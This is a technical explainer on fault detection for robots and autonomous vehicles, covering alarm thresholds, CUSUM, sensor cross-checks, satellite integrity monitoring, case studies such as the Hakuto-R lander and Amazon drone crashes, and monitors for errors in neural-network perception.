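At ten tests a second, the robot runs 36,000 tests an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% per test would mean 360 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 36. Even at the lower rate, the robot would be stopped a tenth of the time if each false alarm halted it for ten seconds.

Suppose the camera develops a fault once in 1,000 hours. The monitor raises 36,000 false alarms in that time. Even if it also catches the fault, an operator who has seen thousands of false alarms will probably ignore the real one.

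Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 36 million per test. For a normal distribution, that means a threshold of about 31, or a residual of 1.67 metres. The higher threshold delays the detection of real faults. If a sudden fault makes every measured distance 0.9 metres too long and the predictions stay correct, each reading has a 39% probability of exceeding the 0.1% threshold, so the alarm comes after 2.6 readings on average. With a threshold of 31, the probability falls to about 0.5%, and the average delay is 19 seconds.

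CUSUM offers a better trade for small, persistent errors. Bourazas gives an approximation by David Siegmund for the average number of tests until an alarm:

N ≈ (exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

For a healthy sensor k is 0.33, and the exponential term dominates. To get the delay after a fault, one subtracts the shift from k, which gives 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.34. The exponential term then almost vanishes, and N grows only in proportion to the limit. For the 0.2-metre bias at ten tests a second, the formula gives:

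| Limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the bias appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 11 | 23 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 17 | 21 hours | 5.0 seconds |
| 23 | 1,080 hours | 6.7 seconds |

The limit of 5 in the earlier example is therefore useless on this robot, even though it triggers an alarm quickly. Each increase of 6 in the limit makes false alarms about 50 times rarer and adds only 1.8 seconds of delay. These figures are for monitoring one direction, and monitoring both doubles the false alarms.

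A delay of 6.7 seconds is still long for a robot among people, since the robot covers 10 metres in that time. Developers can't rely on the alarm alone to enforce the 2-metre rule. They could make the robot keep an estimated distance of at least 2.2 metres, so that an undetected bias of 0.2 metres doesn't break the rule, and use CUSUM to make sure the bias doesn't last all day.

### Requiring repeated alarms

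Engineers often set a sensitive threshold for each test but act only when alarms repeat. Suppose the monitor issues a warning when at least three of the last five tests raise alarms. If each test has a false-alarm probability p of 0.001 and the tests are independent, a new false warning requires an alarm in the latest test and in two of the previous four. There are six ways to choose those two, so the probability is about 6p³, or 6 in a billion. At ten tests a second, this gives about one false warning every 4,600 hours.

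The rule also detects the sudden 0.9-metre error faster than a single test with a similar false-alarm rate. It has a 29% chance of triggering within the first five readings, compared with less than 3% for a threshold of 31.

Monitors differ in how they decide that repeated alarms indicate a fault. In *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016), a monitor declares an aircraft's airspeed sensor faulty after three threshold exceedances in the past ten tests. The thresholds are the lowest that produced no false alarms in fault-free simulations with winds of up to 20 knots, so stronger winds could still cause some. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a run of alarms changes a robot's label from healthy to suspect, and a longer run changes it to fault. A separate check catches robots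 that have stalled, even when their residuals are small. The monitor also declares no new faults while the filter's estimate is very uncertain, which avoids false alarms but withholds warnings when they may be most needed.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. Sunlight reflecting off a shop window, for example, may spoil the camera's distance estimates for several images in a row. Suppose false alarms still occur in 0.1% of tests, but half of them are followed immediately by another. A quarter of all bursts then last for at least three tests, and the rule gives about 4.5 false warnings an hour, roughly 20,000 times as many as calculated for independent tests.

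Correlation between successive readings also makes CUSUM raise more false alarms. In an example from Bourazas, a chart raises a false alarm every 200 tests on average when readings are independent, but every 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to model the correlation, subtract the part of each reading that the previous one predicts, and test what remains. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* recommends either this or setting the threshold from recorded data instead of the chi-squared table.

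High thresholds also have a weakness, because real sensors produce large errors far more often than a normal distribution predicts. Kharwar compared GPS readings from a wheeled robot on a university campus with a more accurate reference. If the errors had been normally distributed with the receiver's stated standard deviation of 3 metres, 1% of horizontal errors would have exceeded about 9 metres. On 15 June 2012, the median error was 2.6 metres, lower than this model implies, but 1% of the errors exceeded 21 metres.

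### A correct reading rejected above the Moon

On 26 April 2023, Japan time, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon. ispace (2023) analysed the flight data and found that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The gap between the measurement and the lander's own estimate was larger than expected, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and rejected its altitude data from then on.

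The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell freely to the surface. According to SpaceNews, the blocked sensor was a laser rangefinder that had worked correctly, and the lander hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second. The two accounts are consistent, because a fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres per second.

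Neither account explains how a 3-kilometre jump led to a 5-kilometre error. Drift may have contributed. Without the rangefinder, the lander had to rely on its inertial measurement unit, which tracks motion by adding up accelerations, so small errors accumulate over time.

ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed. But the company changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021. SpaceNews reports that the original site was a plain with few craters. ispace concluded that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route.

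A large residual shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle acted on a false height near Amsterdam in 2009, while the lander's software discarded a true one. Waiting for repeated alarms would probably not have helped the lander, because every reading after the rim would also have disagreed with the estimate. Repeated alarms rule out brief noise, but they cannot distinguish a broken sensor from a wrong prediction. The software needed other evidence to do that, such as a terrain map that included the rim or a second altitude sensor. It also blocked the rangefinder permanently, so later correct readings could not fix the estimate.

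Ground robots can keep rejecting a good sensor in the same way. Kharwar compared his FusionCore with robot_localization, a widely used program that relied on the stated GPS error of 3 metres. On 4 February 2012, the median GPS error was only 5.6 metres, though 5% of the errors exceeded 46 metres. Most readings should therefore have passed, but Kharwar found that robot_localization rejected so many that it effectively navigated by the robot's wheels. Its root-mean-square position error was 265.5 metres. The position estimate had probably already drifted so far that good readings looked wrong.

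FusionCore estimates the GPS noise from its last 50 residuals and widens its threshold when they grow. Its typical error that day was 49.7 metres, and it did better on ten of the twelve runs. However, a fault that develops slowly can also inflate the noise estimate and so go undetected.

A looser gate failed badly in the 20 August 2012 run. After 211 seconds without usable GPS, FusionCore relaxed its threshold to accept the first readings that returned. Within 24 seconds, it had accepted 105 readings that were 720 to 840 metres off, which pulled its estimate about 788 metres from the true position. FusionCore's typical error over the whole run was 98.3 metres, compared with 10.6 metres for robot_localization, whose overly strict gate happened to keep the bad readings out.

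Kharwar proposes rejecting any reading that implies a speed above a limit such as 20 metres per second, and calculates an implied speed of about 3,400 metres per second for this case. The correct figure is about 3.4 metres per second (720 metres in 211 seconds), so the check would catch this reading only if the limit were close to the robot's real top speed. The robot usually drove at about 1.5 metres per second.

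If FusionCore rejects ten positions in a row from a camera-based map, it treats the map as having restarted and realigns it with the filter's current position. This suits a map that has jumped, but on the lander the same rule would have adjusted the correct altitude readings to fit the wrong estimate.

### Learned predictions

Some systems are too complicated to model well by hand, so developers train a prediction model on records of normal operation. Nandakumar and colleagues review several examples that use LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences. One predicted spacecraft telemetry and flagged large deviations using a threshold that adapted to the data. Another learned to reconstruct the camera, sound and joint signals of a robot that feeds people. Its reconstruction error, which serves as the residual, rose when someone bumped the spoon or something covered the person's face.

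Such a network usually supplies no trustworthy S, so developers have to set the threshold from fault-free records. This works well for a modest false-alarm rate. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* gives a threshold that allows for the limited number of samples, and with many samples the false-alarm rate comes close to the intended one. But developers would need several thousand hours of fault-free operation to check a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 hours. A learned predictor can also be wrong in new surroundings. One trained only on landings on plains would have mispredicted the readings at a crater rim too.

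*Schur-Neural KF* (2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps the Kalman filter and adds a learned correction designed to keep the scores following the chi-squared distribution. It is tested on a simple model of a wheeled robot that measures its distance and direction to three beacons. The filters do not account for the correlation between disturbances in the robot's motion and errors in its measurements. In 1,500 test runs, the measured directions had a 10% chance of a fault at each of 45 steps, and the filter skipped any reading that failed a test meant to reject 1% of healthy readings. That makes about 6,750 faults and 60,750 healthy readings, of which a correctly calibrated test should wrongly reject about 600.

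The experiments suggest that the corrected filter's residuals keep their statistical meaning and can still help reject faulty readings. However, the faults tested were large, at 9 to 11 standard deviations, or about 15 to 19 degrees. The loose camera's bias was only 0.67 standard deviations, so success on these faults is little evidence that the filter would detect it.

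## Comparing sensors with one another to find the faulty one

When a reading disagrees with a prediction, either can be wrong, and the Hakuto-R lander's software rejected a correct reading. If a system has several sensors, a monitor can also compare them with one another. Fault detection means establishing that something is wrong, and fault identification (or isolation) means finding out which part is faulty. A delivery robot may have to stop if its monitor detects only that one of its position estimates is wrong, but it can continue with its lidar and camera if the monitor identifies the satellite receiver as faulty.

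### Why two sensors are not enough

Suppose the robot estimates how far it has come along a street in three ways. The lidar gives 10.0 metres, the camera 10.1 and the satellite receiver 12.0. A healthy estimate is always within 0.3 metres of the truth, so two healthy estimates can differ by at most 0.6 metres. The lidar and camera estimates differ by only 0.1 metres, but the satellite estimate differs from them by 2.0 and 1.9 metres. Each of those two pairs must therefore contain a wrong estimate. If only one estimate is wrong, it is the satellite receiver's, because that is the only one in both pairs.

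Without the camera, the robot would have two readings, 10.0 and 12.0 metres, and couldn't tell which was wrong. Averaging them wouldn't help, because 11.0 metres would differ from the true distance by at least 0.7 metres whichever sensor was right.

Even three estimates can be too few to identify the faulty sensor. Suppose healthy estimates are within 0.3 metres of the truth, so that any two differ by at most 0.6 metres. If the lidar estimates 10.0 metres, the camera 10.5 and the satellite receiver 11.0, only the lidar and the satellite receiver differ by more than 0.6 metres, and either could be at fault. The robot can still use the middle estimate. As long as at most one estimate is wrong, the middle one is either healthy or lies between two healthy ones, so it is within 0.3 metres of the truth.

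### Diagnostic graphs

A real perception system has many more parts, and some use the outputs of others. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) organises the checks on such a system as a diagnostic graph. The system consists of modules, such as a camera-based object detector, and their outputs, such as a list of detected objects. Each module and output has one or more failure modes, which serve as the fault hypotheses. For example, an output might lack an object or put it in the wrong place. The paper uses "fault" and "failure" broadly, so a neural network that runs correctly but misses an unfamiliar object also counts as faulty.

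The graph links each consistency test to the failure modes it can reveal. Other links encode prior knowledge, such as that a wrong output implies a failure in the module that produced it. The monitor runs all the tests, collects the results (called a syndrome) and infers which faults could have caused them.

How well comparing sensors can identify the faulty one depends on how reliable the tests are. An ideal test would fail whenever anything it covers is wrong. Comparisons are usually less reliable, because two object detectors trained on similar data can make the same mistake and agree. In the "Weak-OR" model, a test gives an unpredictable result if everything it covers is wrong. In the "Weaker-OR" model, a failed test still proves that a fault exists, but a pass doesn't rule one out.

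Diagnosability is the largest number k of simultaneous faults that the monitor can identify correctly whatever the test results. If the monitor compares n estimates in pairs and the tests follow the Weak-OR model, k is at most (n − 1)/2, because the healthy estimates must outnumber the faulty ones. Each estimate must also take part in at least k comparisons. With three estimates, all compared with one another, the monitor can therefore identify one fault. It needs five estimates to identify any two faults, so adding only a fourth doesn't raise k.

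### Choosing the most plausible explanation

Antonante and colleagues compare three ways of inferring faults from test results. Their deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test. In the street example, the satellite receiver is involved in both failed comparisons, so a fault in the receiver alone explains them. With only two sensors, a fault in either one would explain a failed comparison equally well, so this method cannot determine which is faulty.

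The probabilistic method also uses how often each part fails and how often each test is wrong. It combines these probabilities in a factor graph, a network that breaks a large probability calculation into small pieces, and looks for the most likely combination of faults. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot's camera detector is wrong 2% of the time and its lidar detector 0.5%. A comparison catches a fault in either with a probability of 90%, and gives a false alarm about 1% of the time when both are healthy. After a failed comparison, the probability is 56% that only the camera is wrong, 14% that only the lidar is, and 30% that it was a false alarm. The method can therefore identify the sensor more likely to be faulty even when there are only two, but in this case it relies entirely on their past error rates, which may not apply on a foggy day.

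The learned method uses a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. The network trains on examples with known faults and learns to predict directly which failure modes are active.

The monitors were tested on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator that also supplied the ground truth. The simulated car detected obstacles with a lidar, a radar and a front camera. It drove through ten difficult scenarios at different times of day and in different weather, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys. The monitor compared the object lists from the three sensors and from the module that fuses them. It checked each of the six pairs of lists for missing or falsely detected objects, positions more than 2.5 metres apart and conflicting labels, for a total of 18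 tests.

| Method | Correct judgements on individual failure modes | Correct judgements on whether anything was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network (by the first measure) | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Blame whichever source the designer ranks as less reliable | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame both sources | 84.8% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was best at identification, but its lead over the simple reliability ranking was only about 24 of 2,640 judgements (165 test samples with 16 failure modes each). The test samples also came from the same ten scenarios as the training samples, which probably inflates the trained methods' scores. Most failure modes are inactive most of the time, so high accuracy is easier to reach than it looks. In the reported results, 85% of the faults that the factor graph reported were real, but it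 found only 67% of those that occurred.

The simple rules detected faults much better because they raise an alarm whenever any test fails, while the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A robot could use both, slowing down as soon as any test fails and then using the factor graph to decide which sensor to stop trusting. The factor graph is fast enough for this, taking about 0.8 milliseconds.

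Linking the graphs for two successive moments lets the monitor check, for example, that an object has not suddenly vanished. This raised the factor graph's identification accuracy only slightly, to 93.6%, but the best model's false reports about outputs fell from about 10% to 3%.

Antonante and colleagues calculate that the monitor can always identify up to five active failure modes if the tests are ideal, and up to three under the Weak-OR model. But they count a module and its output separately, so a single missed object already makes two failure modes. The guarantee therefore covers only two faulty modules with ideal tests and one under the Weak-OR model. There is no guarantee under the Weaker-OR model, which they used for the deterministic method in the driving experiments.

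### How satellite receivers exclude a bad signal

Aircraft receivers for satellite navigation have long used the same principle, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It has four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs four satellites. With only four, a false signal produces a false position, and the receiver has no extra measurement to check it against. With a fifth, the receiver can detect that the measurements are inconsistent. With a sixth, it can leave out each signal in turn and recalculate. If one signal is bad and the error is large enough, only the set without it will be consistent. The street example had one unknown instead of four, so two estimates were enough to detect a fault and three to identify its source.

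A small error may still slip through these tests, so the receiver also computes a protection level. This is a bound on the position error, and the true error should exceed it without a warning only with a very small, specified probability. One way to calculate it is to compare the position from all signals, x_all, with the position x_i from all signals except signal i. If signal i is the bad one, it cannot affect x_i. The error in x_all is then at most the sum of two distances:

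|x_all − x_true| ≤ |x_all − x_i| + |x_i − x_true|

The receiver can measure |x_all − x_i|, and it raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold T_i. The other distance, |x_i − x_true|, contains only ordinary noise with standard deviation σ_i, so it almost never exceeds Kσ_i for a large enough K. Since any signal could be the bad one, the receiver takes the worst case:

protection level = the largest value of T_i + Kσ_i

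In a simplified one-coordinate example, suppose six equally good readings each have a standard deviation of 3 metres. The average of any five has a standard deviation of 1.34 metres, and the difference between that average and the average of all six has a standard deviation of 0.55 metres. If the engineers set both limits at five standard deviations, the protection level is 6.7 + 2.7 = 9.4 metres. With only four readings, it rises to 13 metres.

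The receiver compares this figure with an alert limit, the largest error acceptable for the current task. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the aircraft must not rely on the position for that task, even if the actual error is small. A bound of 9.4 metres would be useless to a delivery robot that has to stay on a pavement 2 metres wide. The calculation also usually assumes a single bad signal, but on a city street a tall building can reflect several at once. The calculation can allow for pairs of bad signals, but this raises the protection level further.

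### When sensors agree and are wrong

Antonante and colleagues also ran a scenario they had not used for training, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera missed it, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when stopping would have taken 1.4 seconds. In ten more runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. But for a few metres of the original run, the deer was outside the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, and because they agreed, the monitor reported no fault. The authors suggest that the monitor could keep a record of the deer, since it is probably still nearby after it leaves the radar's view.

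The test for missing objects can produce false agreement because it compares only how many objects each source reports. A camera that misses a pedestrian but reports a litter bin that isn't there still passes. The position test may catch this, but only if the false object is at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. That tolerance is far too wide for a robot that must keep 2 metres from people.

Such faults are especially dangerous when they have a common cause. If the camera and the lidar each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If 5% of the misses come from a cause that affects both sensors, both miss the same person about once in 20,000 encounters, or 50 times as often.

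Fog is one such cause. Its droplets scatter both visible light and a lidar's infrared pulses, so a camera and a lidar can lose a pedestrian at the same distance. Radar uses waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog largely unaffected, so it makes a better check than a second camera. The robot could also test how far it can see by looking for a wall that its map shows 20 metres away. If neither the camera nor the lidar finds the wall, their agreement that the pavement is empty is only weak evidence that it is.

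Comparing two sensors can fail to reveal an error in a map they share. Suppose the lidar and the camera both locate the robot by matching what they detect against the same map, and a surveyor has entered a row of buildings 2 metres too far north. Both position estimates will then be 2 metres off, and the comparison between them will pass. Shared software can cause the same problem, for instance if one program converts both sensors' measurements into the robot's coordinates using the wrong angle.

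An attacker can deliberately make false measurements agree. Forging one navigation satellite's signal tends to expose the attack, because the forged signal contradicts the others. But an attacker who imitates all the satellites can time the signals to fit a single false position. The receiver then finds no inconsistency, excludes no satellites and reports a normal protection level. In the street example, adding 5 metres to all three estimates would leave the differences between them unchanged. Only evidence that the attacker doesn't control can reveal the shift. The robot's wheel sensors would show that it had not moved 5 metres, although a shift that grows slowly can look like wheel drift. Several antennas can show that all the signals arrive from one direction, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky.

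### The Amazon drone crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. They had cut power to their propellers at 66 and 56 metres above the ground. Bloomberg reviewed documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, for an account published in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). It reported that false lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as landed, and that a software update had made the lidars more prone to errors in rain.

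The software update is well established as a cause of the crashes, but the role of rain is doubtful. The NTSB record for one of the drones, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power. An NTSB statement quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) gives the same cause. Neither mentions rain, and FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the final NTSB report found no rain in the area that day.

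The previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushes in on landing. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, and three unnamed people said the switches might have prevented the crashes. The NTSB did not mention the switches in its probable-cause finding. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function.

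If the rule was as described, the unnamed sources are probably right. At 66 metres, nothing would have pressed either switch, so the two switches would have outvoted the lidar and the propellers would have kept turning. The switches also complemented the lidar well because they work by contact, so an error in the altitude software would not press them. The second drone was no safeguard, since it failed in the same way four minutes later. According to Claims Journal, Amazon has since said that it uses multiple sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading can no longer cause an accident.

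The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If a drone fails to detect that it has landed, its propellers keep running on the ground and endanger anyone nearby, but a person or a timer can stop them. If it wrongly detects a landing at 66 metres, it switches off its motors and falls. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for switching the motors off than for leaving them on.

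### Whether more sensors help or confuse

*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) presents diverse redundancy as one of the main ways to make automated driving dependable. Diverse redundancy means doing the same job with different methods, such as measuring depth with both a lidar and a pair of cameras. The extra source can be outside the vehicle, as when a car sees a traffic light with its camera and also receives the light's state by radio.

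The opposing argument, which Tesla has used to defend its camera-only design, is that sensors which contradict each other leave the software unsure which to believe. There is something to this when a car has only two. Cheng and colleagues list several rules for combining reports, and a calculation shows what each costs. Suppose every detector misses 1% of people and reports a person in 1% of empty scenes, and that the errors are independent:

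| Rule for reporting a person | People missed | False reports in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two detectors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two detectors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three detectors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two detectors, the designer can reduce either misses or false reports, but only by roughly doubling the other. Critics of extra sensors object to this ambiguity, and false reports matter because needless braking is dangerous on a fast road. A third detector largely removes the trade-off, provided that its errors are independent of the others'. Three cameras facing the same low sun would have an error rate far above 0.03%, because the glare would affect them all at once.

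Removing a sensor prevents disagreements without correcting the errors that cause them. A car with only a camera never has to resolve a conflict between a camera that detects an empty road and a radar that detects a deer, but it also gets no warning that the camera may be wrong. The stronger argument against an extra sensor is that it brings its own false alarms, calibration errors and software, and may fail together with the existing sensors.

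How much a conflict matters also depends on whether the system can respond safely without knowing which sensor is right. The delivery robot usually can. If its camera puts a pedestrian at 1.8 metres and its lidar puts the same person at 2.6, it can act on the smaller distance and stop. At walking pace, a false alarm usually delays a parcel at worst. For a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour with a lorry close behind, braking and continuing could both be dangerous, so the car has more to gain from a third, independent sensor.

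## Detecting errors in learned perception

Comparing sensors helps only if a second sensor can check the same thing. On the delivery robot, only the camera and the neural network that interprets its images can tell a person from a post. If the network labels a person as a post, the robot will not apply the 2-metre rule and may pass the person at half a metre, even though the distance reading is correct and the image is sharp. To catch this error, a monitor has to check for signs that the network has made a mistake.

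### How a healthy camera yields a wrong scene

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, mention driving systems that mistook a full moon for a traffic light and a stop sign on a billboard for a real one. A camera test would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake lay in the interpretation. Ferreira and colleagues sort the inputs that cause such mistakes into groups:

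- Ordinary inputs can cause errors because no network is perfect, even on images like those it trained on. At the time of their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, was right about 91% of the time.
- Unknown classes leave the network without a correct answer. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, has no class for dogs, so a network trained on it cannot label a dog that crosses the road.
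- Shifted conditions change how known objects look. A network trained by day may fail at night, and one that knows trucks may not recognise an overturned one.
- Adversarial inputs are deliberate. Someone might paint black lines on a road so that a network takes them for lane markings. Ferreira and colleagues warn that such attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors too.

The same perception error can have several causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe that fails to recognise a traffic sign. The sign may be Chinese and so lie outside the operational design domain. It may be a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. Or the developers may have chosen the training settings with the best overall score, which happened to produce a network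 that had not learned this sign. In the last case the image is not unusual, so a monitor that looks for unusual images will miss the error.

### Why the network's own confidence is a poor warning

A classification network computes one number, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax formula turns these logits into confidences:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

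Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and k is the number of classes. Suppose the robot's network has only three classes, person, post and bin, and outputs logits of 5, 1 and 0 for an image. Its confidence that the image shows a person is then 97.6%.

The confidences always add up to 100%, so even when the object is a dog, they are divided among "person", "post" and "bin". They depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 10, 6 and 5 also give "person" a confidence of 97.6%, although all three are much higher than the earlier ones. A confidence of 97.6% therefore means that "person" fits much better than "post" or "bin", but it does not show that "person" fits well.

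Training can also inflate confidence, because it keeps widening the gap between the logit of the correct class and those of the others. With two classes, logits of 1 and 0 give a confidence of 73%. Multiplying both by 5 raises it to 99.3% without any new evidence. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that the label is right, though low confidence is still a good reason to slow down.

### What a monitor can read instead

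Some monitors use only the input image. One kind uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on normal images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels serves as a warning score. This works best when the whole image changes, as in fog. A distant pedestrian of 20 × 50 pixels covers only 0.05% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image, so even a complete failure to rebuild the person barely changes the average. The score also cannot reveal a badly trained perception network, because it does not depend on that network.

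Other monitors read the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way from pixels to answer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image's features z lie from the average μ of the training images:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary and how they vary together. For a single feature, D² is the squared difference divided by the variance, like the residual score r²/S. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. D² is about 1 if both are 1 above average, but 20 if one is 1 above and the other 1 below, although the ordinary distance from the average is the same in both cases.

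A monitor at the output can use the logits directly, because softmax discards their overall level. One such measure is the energy score, −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)). It is about −5 and −10 for the two sets of logits above, so it separates two images to which softmax assigns the same confidence. The higher value, −5, indicates the less familiar image.

A monitor can also compare the outputs of an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. If their answers differ widely, at least some must be wrong. But running ten networks takes roughly ten times as much computing as running one, and networks that were all trained on data without dogs may give a dog the same wrong label. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It takes less computing to train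 than an ensemble, but about as much to run.

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that changes the current camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then runs the driving network again. Slightly darkening the image, raising its contrast, blurring it or adding noise should leave the steering almost unchanged. Mirroring the image should reverse the steering. If the network steers 10 degrees left for the original and 4 degrees right for the mirror image, the expected answer was 10 degrees right, so the score is the difference of 6 degrees. The monitor smooths this score over the last ten images to avoid alarms from single frames.

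The delivery robot's detector should find the same people in an image and its mirrored copy, with their positions mirrored. This check needs no labels or second sensor, but it won't catch the error if the detector misses a person in both versions.

### Setting the alarm threshold

All these scores need a threshold. The chi-squared thresholds for residuals assume normally distributed errors, and perception scores rarely follow a known distribution. A conformal p-value replaces that assumption with a comparison to recorded scores. Developers collect n scores from cases in which the system worked correctly, and the monitor ranks each new score among them:

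p = (1 + number of recorded scores at least as extreme as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 1 of 99 recorded scores is at least as extreme as the new one, p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. If the new case is also healthy and every ordering of the 100 scores is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The probability that it is among the two most extreme is therefore 2/100. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.02 will do so in at most 2% of healthy cases. With 99 recorded scores, p cannot fall below 0.01, so an alarm limit below 0.01 requires more data.

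Exchangeability is the assumption that every ordering is equally probable. Independent scores from the same conditions satisfy it, but scores from video frames usually don't. At ten frames a second, 99 frames cover about ten seconds, perhaps on one shady street. When the robot turns a corner into low sun, every new frame may score higher than all 99, even if the network still detects every person. The p-value is then 0.01 for hundreds of frames in a row.

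Developers can reduce the problem by treating a whole trip as one case and recording only its highest score. They then need 99 trips instead of ten seconds of video. The new trip must still resemble the recorded ones, so scores from summer trips give no guarantee for winter. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing almost every error.

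### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

Guérin and colleagues argue that perception monitors should be scored on whether they reject the network's wrong predictions and accept its right ones. Many researchers instead test how well monitors detect out-of-distribution inputs, which Guérin and colleagues consider the wrong target because familiar inputs can be dangerous and unfamiliar ones safe.

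One of their examples shows how much detecting unfamiliar images can differ from detecting errors. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 images of each kind, rejects every brightened image as unfamiliar, and accepts every ordinary one. It rejects 804 images that the network classified correctly and accepts 63 that it misclassified. The monitor therefore catches only 196 of the 259 errors, and about four in five of its alarms are false.

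Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using two network designs and 27 sets of such images. Some sets showed only unknown classes, which the network could not label correctly. Even with these sets, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half the tests, and it did worse with altered and adversarial images. Which of six real monitors performed best also depended on whether they were judged on detecting unfamiliar images or network errors.

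They also found that leaving misclassified images out of a monitor's training data can improve it. Their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from these treats some errors as normal. Without them, one simple monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain is small, but it adds no computation while the robot is running.

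*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same target, which fits the robot's immediate problem because the robot has to react to a missed person whether or not the image is unusual. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) links missed errors to lower safety and needless alarms to lower availability. The perfect detector in the example performs poorly on both safety and availability.

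Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful because, as Hodge and colleagues point out, safety claims hold only within the operational design domain. If a robot that was never tested in snow drives into it, a run of correct detections doesn't replace the missing evidence. Developers can measure wrong predictions only on labelled images, and those cover only conditions that someone thought to collect. So it makes sense to treat unfamiliar inputs as a reason for caution, but not to report detecting them as detecting errors. Some wrong predictions also matter more than others, since mistaking a person for a post can cause harm and mistaking a post for a bin doesn't.

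### How to measure a monitor's performance

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct predictions score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The error has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a monitor that scores every error above every correct prediction gets 1.

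The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a robot uses only one. Another common measure therefore sets the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of errors, and reports the fraction of correct predictions that trigger an alarm. Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly on this measure. If a monitor ranks 90% of errors above every correct prediction and the remaining 10% below all of them, its AUROC is 0.90, but it has to raise an alarm on every correct prediction to catch 95% of errors. A monitor that ranks every error above 90% of the correct predictions and below the rest also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches all the errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At ten images a second, even that would mean about one false alarm every second, so the rate must be far lower when errors are rare.

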